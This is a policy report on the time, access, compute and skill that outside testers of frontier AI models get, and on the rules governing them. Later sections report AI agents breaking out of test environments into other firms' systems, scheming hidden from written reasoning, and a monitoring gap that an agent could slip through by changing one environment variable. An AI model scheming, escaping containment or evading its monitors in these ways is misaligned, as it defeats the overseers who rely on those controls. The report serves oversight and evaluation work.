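Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. The parameters of a leading model are worth a fortune to a competitor, who could run a stolen copy without paying for the training. Even log-probabilities can reveal trade secrets. At the last step, a model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × h

Here h is a list of internal numbers and W is a fixed table of parameters. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and h has 8,192 numbers, each answer comes with 100,000 scores that depend on only those 8,192 numbers. An outsider who collects the full scores for 10,000 varied prompts can work out how many independent numbers lie behind them, which is the model's internal width. Charnock and colleagues include this kind of reverse engineering among the risks of grey-box access.

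A tester's results can also be dangerous, since a list of working attacks would help criminals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason for keeping some safety information private, along with commercially sensitive details about computing power and training. Giving testers access also takes staff time, because somebody has to set it up and supervise it.

Casper and colleagues propose to prevent theft with what they call "de facto white-box" access. The tester can run any analysis on the model, but only on the developer's machines, and can't copy the parameters. Companies can add secure rooms and non-disclosure agreements, as other industries do for audits. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and one staff member to handle the testers' requests.

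These measures address most of the worry about theft, but testers have secrets too, such as private test questions that a developer could train its next model on. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that any arrangement has to protect both sides. De facto white-box access protects the developer but gives the tester less protection, because the tester's questions have to run on the developer's machines. Secure hardware and cryptography could in principle hide the model from the tester and the questions from the developer, but Charnock and colleagues expect that these tools must become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale.

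What evaluators learn inside a laboratory is harder to contain. According to Reuters, the companies fear that evaluators will take one laboratory's secrets to its rivals. One measure under discussion would stop them from working at two laboratories at once. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also worsen the shortage of skilled testers, because METR has only a few dozen staff.

### Removing one limit at a time

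A limit binds if relaxing it, and nothing else, would let the tester learn more. The binding limit differs between common situations:

| Situation | What the tester has | What binds | What would add little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model after release | Time and the parameters | Computing power and skill | Permission from the developer |
| Closed model, three working days before release | Money, skill and a connection to the model | Time | Activations and gradients |
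| Government institute that a company turns away | Money, skill and computing power | The company's consent | A larger budget |
| University group with a closed model after release | Time | Access to the unprotected model, then money | More time |

With an open-weight model, a tester can try everything in Che and colleagues' study without asking for permission. The tester still needs enough chips to hold the model and somebody who can tell a failed attack from a botched training run. Access to the parameters also doesn't include the training data or the developer's internal test results, which many companies keep private. If the tester finds a problem, the developer can't recall the model because its weights are already public.

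The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, enough for four people working eight hours a day to do 96 hours of work. Taylor and colleagues' second team had 160 hours in its first round, plus time beforehand to prepare its methods, and still got four out of five models wrong. Giving a tester activations for three days would therefore probably achieve little, unless the team had already built its tools on similar models. Log-probabilities are an exception because a tester can use them almost immediately.

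Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, the same institute had no access to the model, so more engineers or chips would not have helped it learn anything about the model. A regulator that investigates after an incident is often in a similar position. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes such a regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the model holder's cooperation to see more.

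A university group can study the same closed model for months after its release, but only with the filters on. If the model refuses a question about viruses, the group can't tell whether it could have answered. Access to a version without filters would let the group find out. The group would then want to run long agent tests, at $10,000 or more each, and money would become the binding limit.

If the limits worked like a sum, each extra chip or day would help every tester a little. In these cases they work more like a chain of requirements, where the weakest link determines the result:

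result ≈ smallest of (time, access, computing power, skill)

Each quantity here is a share of what the task requires, and the smallest share limits progress. A tester with all the computing power a task needs but only a tenth of the time gets about a tenth of the way. A developer can therefore make a generous-sounding offer that doesn't help, such as free credits for a university group that needs an unfiltered model.

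### Where one resource can replace another

The chain comparison is too strict for some tasks. Goyal and colleagues tested this directly by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries it had and how large it was. They scored two of the audits by the chance that a probe ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

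One audit tested whether a developer had reported a model's real response or swapped in its response to a different input. Probes given only the final prediction scored about 0.5, however large they were and however many queries they made, so access was the binding limit. Another audit measured the average difference in how a model treats two groups of people. More queries or a larger probe cut the error by up to 0.10, while access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Access was not the binding limit here because the outputs already contained the information needed.

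The third audit, detecting lies by four large language models, falls in between. The table gives average scores:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No access to hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Access to one hidden layer (the activations at one depth of the model) | 0.92 | 0.98 |

For a tester who starts in the top left corner, more transcripts alone add 0.17 to the score, and access to a hidden layer alone adds 0.19. In a strict chain, only the scarcer resource would hold the tester back, and more of the other would add nothing by itself. If the gains simply added up, having both would give 0.73 + 0.17 + 0.19 = 1.09, which is above the maximum of 1. The actual score is 0.98. Some of the shortfall comes from that ceiling, but the two resources also seem to partly substitute for each other. For one of the four models, from the French company Mistral, extra transcripts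 could fully make up for the lack of access to hidden layers.

A tester shouldn't rely on this exchange rate for a new problem. With the most data and access, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, and extra transcripts sometimes lowered their scores on those other kinds. The first two audits also used small, simple classifiers, not language models.

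Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which black-box testers would struggle to find even with the whole training dataset. But they also suggest that log-probabilities or more information could partly make up for a short access period. Both views are probably right. Extra queries can replace access to the model's internals only when the outputs contain at least a faint trace of the relevant information, which a larger sample can bring out.

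A company that refuses to share a model's activations could reasonably offer someone measuring bias ten times as many queries instead, but that offer would not help someone checking whether the company had passed on the model's real answers.

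## Rules on time, access and audits for outside testers

Outside testers depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model, though they can raise money and hire engineers themselves. By December 2026 the European Union, China, three American states and the White House had all adopted rules or agreements that affect what developers owe outsiders. Several deal with time, access or the choice of auditor, but few require a company to act on what outsiders find.

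### What the EU Code commits companies to

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do that. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the incentive to sign as a "presumption of conformity", but under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

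Signatory companies commit to giving evaluation teams the resources listed in Appendix 3.4. Appendix 3.5 extends the same terms to independent external evaluators.

| Resource | Wording of Appendix 3.4 | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" | An example, not a minimum |
| Computing power | "adequate compute budgets" | A commitment without a figure |
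| Staffing | "adequate staffing" | A commitment, but the company may accept an outside evaluator's word that it has enough staff |
| Access | "adequate access to the model", with internals "as appropriate" | A commitment whose extent depends on the risk and the method |

The 20 business days follow the words "for example", so a signatory's binding duty is the more general one of allowing enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests competently. A company that offers ten days, as Anthropic has given METR, could argue that the tests were familiar, but it would have to explain why the usual figure did not apply.

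Under the Code's commitment on computing power, the budget must be adequate, "including" for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. A company that paid for a single pass through a benchmark but refused to pay for reruns would therefore break its commitment. This minimum is probably more useful than a sum in euros, which would soon be out of date.

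The glossary also defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. An evaluator could use this definition to demand access to a model's activations, arguing that the model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The developer could reply that outputs are enough for the risk in question. They would have to settle the dispute between themselves or persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

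The Code lists qualifications that indicate skill, such as a relevant doctorate, three years of work in the field, or having developed a widely used evaluation method. Teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk itself, so programmers should not test for biological weapons risks without a biologist on the team.

Measure 3.5 sets more generous terms for the period after release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable public version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A university group could then test these without paying for tokens, provided that the company selects the group under the criteria it has to publish.

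The company may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing if they follow the disclosure procedure and avoid deliberate harm. It also cannot block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in exceptional cases. Thirty business days is about 42 calendar days, the same length as the shortest gap between Claude Opus releases in 2026. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit for testers who work before release, so a contract that requires written approval before publication, as OpenAI's does, could still keep them from publishing.

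Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, the company must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. But the company sets the criteria and makes the judgement, and an outside evaluator who finds a serious danger cannot veto it.

The company's report to the AI Office on each model must, however, describe how outside evaluators' input affected the decision. It must also describe the access and resources the evaluators had, unless they supply that information themselves. The AI Office should therefore know how long evaluators had access, even where the public record does not show it. The public may still not find out, because companies need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

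### When a signatory can skip outside evaluation

The Code has two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code appeared, or one whose risks the company has since assessed in full and found acceptable. The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
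- The model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Since the exception applies risk by risk, a model could need outside testers for hacking but not for biological weapons.

The conditions for this exception fall well short of proof, although the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from AI, summarised it as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". The developer runs the benchmarks and decides whether the exception applies, and equal scores on saturated tests are weak evidence of comparable safety. The Code reduces this problem by calling for state-of-the-art benchmarks and a safety margin, but outsiders cannot check the decision before release.

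The second exception applies when a company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It may then proceed without them, but must treat their absence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Skilled testers are scarce enough that a company could search in good faith and find none. A company could also make its search fail by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept, and Appendix 3.5 does not address this.

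### What the Commission can do itself

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is enough to incur a fine.

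An expert the Commission appoints therefore has legal backing that the UK AI Security Institute lacks. That backing probably does little for testing before release, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission did not yet have these powers when it failed to get access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model was not on general sale.

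The Commission's first use of these powers may settle how far they reach. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after the companies' AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. In October The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could have little power over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

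### Standards for evaluators and grades for audits

Laws that call for outside assessment mostly leave others to define what makes it good. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of independent testing organisations. It sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, the access it gets and what it discloses about the arrangement. If an evaluator follows the standard, readers can tell a test under reasonable conditions from one in which the developer controlled everything. Nobody can compel a developer to accept the standard, so it has force only if evaluators turn down work that doesn't meet it, which is difficult for organisations that rely on companies' goodwill.

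Governments have also begun to write guidance. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States, published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The document does not cover red teaming or tests of agents, two of the main methods for finding dangerous behaviour.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to express how much confidence an audit deserves. Charnock and colleagues' access levels instead describe what a tester can see and do.

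| Level | What the audit can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
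| AAL-3 | A fuller picture of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Nobody can yet deliver AAL-4, but a reader who sees that a company "passed an audit" would naturally assume something close to it. Stating the level would correct that impression. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to carry conditions and to lapse automatically once those conditions no longer hold. For instance, a finding that a filter blocks certain requests would expire when the developer replaced the filter.

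### Audits under American state law

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in early July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that learns to train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations can keep that model outside the law.

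Each year such a developer must hire a third party to check whether it has complied with the Act's section on frontier AI frameworks. The developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and how it manages risks from internal use.

How much this helps model testers depends on what the developer has promised. If its framework guarantees outside evaluators 20 business days and they get three, the auditor has to report a material deviation. If the framework promises only "sufficient time", the auditor has little basis for judging whether three days is too short. The law may therefore encourage developers to make vaguer promises.

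The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists.

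The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version too. The auditor must recommend improvements where it finds deviations, but the developer doesn't have to adopt them. The attorney general can sue over breaches of the Act itself, for up to $1 million for the first breach and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, 100 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat breach.

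California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, rely on disclosure rather than audits. California requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by disclosing that fact. According to Levi and colleagues, the Illinois law generally tracks both states' laws apart from the audit, which Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, writes has "no analog in California or New York law".

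None of the three laws sets a minimum period of access for outside testers. Illinois lets developers publish their risk assessment "concurrently with" the launch, so outsiders may first read about a danger on the day the public gets the model. The state gets somewhat more information, because developers must send it summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months.

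Federal law could override these state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the three laws as an effective national standard and notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI had proposed in June that federal law adopt the three states' rules, bar states from adding their own, and strengthen CAISI. The proposal would extend the audit duty to the whole country, but states could no longer try stricter rules.

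### Federal testing and the White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that replaced the institute, renegotiated both and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) quotes a CAISI statement that it "will conduct pre-deployment evaluations". The agreements give CAISI early access but create no general right for anyone else, and no published term guarantees CAISI a minimum number of days.

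Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, goes further on hacking. Under the order, as described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and a model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before selected "trusted partners" receive the model. Participation is voluntary. Enterprise DNA (2026), a vendor's website, reports that the administration has finalised the testing framework.

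The American maximum of 30 calendar days is close to the EU's 20 business days (about 28 calendar days), but the EU figure is an example of a reasonable minimum. Giving government testers a model for only three days would comply with the American order, which provides nothing for independent testers.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from developers, but adding them would take time, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would improve the tests, but the public would learn no more than before because the benchmark is secret.

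Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

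On 3 December the administration and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to a Semafor report in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

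Companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. A company could therefore pick an auditor that suits a narrow reading of the job, such as checking that a safety committee met. The gap may be harmless if the auditors spend January preparing or help to shape the standards. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses the deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no fine.

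### China's check before launch

Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials can object before launch, so the company has a strong reason to correct whatever they dislike.

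A 2024 technical document set the numerical requirements for the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must manually check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Companies may do the assessment themselves or hire a third party.

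These thresholds suit a regulator concerned mainly with what a chatbot tells the public. A model could pass the manual check with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, but a tester checking whether it gives help with weapons would worry about a single one. The Measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so they don't cover most internal deployment.

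China's rules therefore give officials binding power over a model's launch, which the American arrangements do not. But the Chinese rules give independent researchers no right to examine a model or publish what they find. The assessment also includes political censorship, which makes it a poor template for other countries to copy in full.

### Objections to windows and compulsory audits

Any minimum window delays some useful releases, which was OpenAI's objection to making previews like GPT-5.6's the norm. A company that gave the American government 30 days and then started 20 business days of testing under the EU Code would wait 58 days in total, nearly the whole gap between two recent Opus models. Neither rule requires this sequence, and most of the testing could take place at the same time, which would bring the delay closer to one month per major model. That seems reasonable for a model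 that may help attackers but excessive for one that adds little to what is already available.

A fixed period is also the wrong length for many updates. Twenty business days is too long for a change to a model's tone, but may be too short to build a suitable test for a new ability to run for weeks unattended. The EU Code handles this fairly well on paper, because its figure is only an example and a similarly safe model is exempt. Its weakness is that the developer decides what counts as minor. A better rule might let small updates go out at once but require the company to send its reasoning to an outside evaluator, who could check a random sample. Minor updates can still add up. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, points out that a system that passed last month may behave differently today.

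Critics of compliance audits have a stronger case, because an Illinois auditor can certify that a developer followed its framework without running the model, and the framework may be weak. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company might well cite a clean audit report in court after an accident.

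Still, a compliance audit can find things that no model test would, such as a manager who ignored an internal warning. It is sensible to require both audits and model tests. Developers prefer to keep some discretion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate".

Compulsory audits may also need more auditors than exist. Even under the voluntary accord, six companies will be looking for auditors in the same month. Large accounting and consulting firms can supply people who check controls, but few of them have tested a frontier model. If there aren't enough qualified auditors, companies will get cheap audits from people who don't know what to ask, which could be worse than no audits because they create false confidence.

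Illinois partly addresses the shortage of auditors by starting its audits about 18 months after the governor signed the law, which is long enough to train some. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the accountants who audit American public companies. They also suggest that organisations form consortia when none has all the necessary expertise. Few people would train as auditors without the demand that compulsory audits create, so the shortage is a better reason to phase in the requirement than to drop it.

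Even with enough auditors, the science of evaluation may not be ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want and that there is little expert agreement on the key risks. Rules that fix a method now could lock in a bad one. The EU Code mostly avoids this by calling for state-of-the-art methods, but this leads to more arguments about which methods qualify.

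### Where other industries make follow-up binding

A drug company in the United States cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The agency aims to decide on a standard application about ten months after accepting it for review. If it refuses, it lists the deficiencies the company must resolve before selling the drug. In AI, several generations of models would come out during a ten-month review. A review that long might still suit a rare release that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the parameters of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

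Aviation has a quicker process. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot issue orders. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board sends to the department, and to give reasons for any refusal. The Federal Aviation Administration can also issue directives that owners must follow before they fly an affected aircraft again.

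American law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, and a supervisory board inspects the auditors. If the board criticises an audit firm's quality controls, the firm has 12 months to fix the problem before the criticism becomes public. Brundage and colleagues propose an auditor of auditors with similar authority, including the power to revoke accreditation.

The 90-day reply rule seems the easiest of these to adopt for AI. It wouldn't delay releases, would need few new experts and would leave the developer free to disagree. Under such a rule, companies would have had to answer the many findings in the Belfer Center study that had no documented company response. A developer could still give an empty reply, so a regulator would need the power to demand a fix when the danger is serious.

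### What each rule provides

The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Nothing" means that the rule gives no specific help to independent testers.

| Rule and status | Time | Computing power | Skill | Access | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: voluntary, in use since 2025 | Enough for the task; 20 business days as an example | Adequate budget, including reruns; free access after release | Indicative qualifications | Adequate, with internals where appropriate | Proceed only if the company judges the risk acceptable; explain the role of outside input |
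| EU AI Act: enforceable since August 2026 | No fixed window before release | Nothing | Commission may appoint experts | Commission can demand it | Commission can require fixes, restrict a model or fine its developer |
| Illinois SB 315: in force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Yearly audit, no window before release | Nothing | Auditor needs demonstrated competence | Materials needed for the audit | Publish the report; no duty to adopt its advice |
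| California SB 53, in force, and New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Disclosure only | No duty to act on outsiders' findings |
| Executive Order 14409: voluntary | Up to 30 days, for government | Nothing | Government specialists | Government only | No published duty |
| CAISI agreements: voluntary, active | No published minimum | No published commitment | Government specialists | CAISI only | No published duty |
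| White House Accord: voluntary, auditors due by 31 December | No window before release | Nothing | Standards for controls due after auditors are hired | No published minimum | No legal duty |
| China's Interim Measures: binding since 2023 | Assessment and filing before launch | Nothing | Company staff or hired assessors | Officials only | Company must satisfy officials |

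## Assessors working inside the companies

Rules that give outsiders time with a model mostly set that time as a period before public release. This is too late if a model can do harm while the developer is still training it, testing it or using it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

### Harm before release

Some evidence supports the view of Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn that outsiders should test models during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, reports that while OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. The paper also reports Apollo's warning that scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing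 another goal, may increase partway through training and then disappear from the model's written reasoning, although the model still does it. In that case, someone who tests only the finished model would see nothing wrong, even if earlier checkpoints contain clear evidence. Testing those checkpoints need not delay a launch, because it can run alongside training.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as "much more promising" than assessments of a single model at its launch, at least for risks from misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The damage an AI agent could do inside a company depends partly on the model, but also on which systems the agent can reach and how well the company monitors it, so two companies could run equally capable models at very different levels of risk.

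Release still matters a lot for misuse, because it multiplies the number of users. Suppose one person in a million wants an AI's help with a serious attack. A company with 5,000 staff has about a 0.5% chance of employing such a person, but 700 million users would include about 700 of them. A company can also vet its staff and monitor them far more closely than it can monitor the public. Launch is therefore a sensible deadline for testing safeguards against criminals, but it is too late to find out whether a company has its own AI agents under control.

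### How embedded assessment works

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. They usually work in the developer's offices. A tester with only an API connection cannot see what the company's own agents are doing or whether anyone is checking them.

METR ran the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool. An agent could change that label and avoid the monitoring entirely by changing a single environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it runs). METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge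 of Anthropic's infrastructure. Even extensive testing through an API would probably not have revealed it, because the flaw was in the software around the model.

METR also found a bug that left agents unmonitored if other agents had started them. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. An evaluator working inside the company can see and test such a fix, whereas outsiders often can't tell whether a company has acted on their findings.

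Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle:

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment | All three as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of comparable staff |
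| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | By invitation, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Where continuous work isn't yet feasible, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree them in advance; the developer gives a specific reason for any refusal of access |
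| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow redactions |
| Where do serious concerns go? | No formal route, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

The argument for continuous assessment is that findings go out of date quickly. A company might give its agents access to a new database the day after the evaluators leave. The American nuclear regulator already stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and the main bank regulator keeps staff at banks with assets above $500 billion. AI companies change their systems much more often than a nuclear plant does, so a yearly visit would give even less assurance about them than about a plant.

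A fixed visit can also be too short. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned two days at OpenAI to investigate the July break-in. They needed six because they had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data and wanted more complete records. OpenAI agreed to the extra visits but could have refused.

Each stage of the recommended escalation route has a weakness. A senior employee responsible for safety may want to play down a finding that would delay a product, or may lack the authority to act on it. A board can overrule managers, but may not be independent enough to want to. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body as a last resort, but expect this to be difficult while the assessments are voluntary. In the meantime, they want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, by when, and why they reject the others. American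 law requires similar written replies after air accident investigations, but no law would require them from developers.

### Which limits it removes

Embedded assessment gives evaluators more time because their work doesn't have to end at a launch. It also gives them deeper access, which a company may be more willing to grant on its own premises, where it can issue the laptops and record who opens which file. Remote access to a model's internals means sending credentials over the internet, where an attacker could steal them.

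Perhaps the largest benefit of working inside a company is better access to information. Evaluators can ask the engineer who built a monitoring system what worries them about it, then check the answer against the incident log. They can also follow up an odd result the same afternoon instead of sending a written question and waiting for a reply.

Skill and labour remain scarce. During the investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood had more material than a small team could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A few more experienced people would have helped them more than extra transcripts. Incomplete access also held them back.

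The number of evaluators limits how far the practice can spread. Anthropic has let in six people from METR. If each of the six companies in the White House Accord hosted a team of that size, together they would need 36 people, one more than METR's entire staff in August 2026. Two separate teams at each company would require 72 people. Some could come from other organisations, but those people would have to leave other work, including testing models before release.

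Even a large team might not know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. An evaluator inside the company has the advantage of being able to check the training data for this, but still lacks a settled way to measure the risk itself.

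### METR's two company-wide assessments

METR has tried two assessments not tied to the launch of a particular model. The first, the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. According to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), METR had technical access to each company's models, reviewed non-public information and prepared a private report for each company. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about what their models could do, how they used AI internally and how they monitored it. METR's three weeks at Anthropic contributed to the report, but most of the assessment relied on what the companies chose to supply.

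METR found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work at these companies. It did not need the companies' approval to publish the report, which gave it more freedom than it has had in some tests of single models. However, the published version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't always tell which conclusions rest on evidence they haven't seen.

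The second assessment examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is

2.5 × 11 × 40 = 1,100 hours,

more than eleven times the 96 hours that a team of four could have worked in the UK institute's three days with Claude Opus 4.6. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse the data.

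METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
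|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 1.4 has two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case the recent acceleration is smaller than it looks. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR could not determine which is right, and most people would want to know before relying on the headline figure.

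*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's models were improving faster. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the speed doubled and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year.

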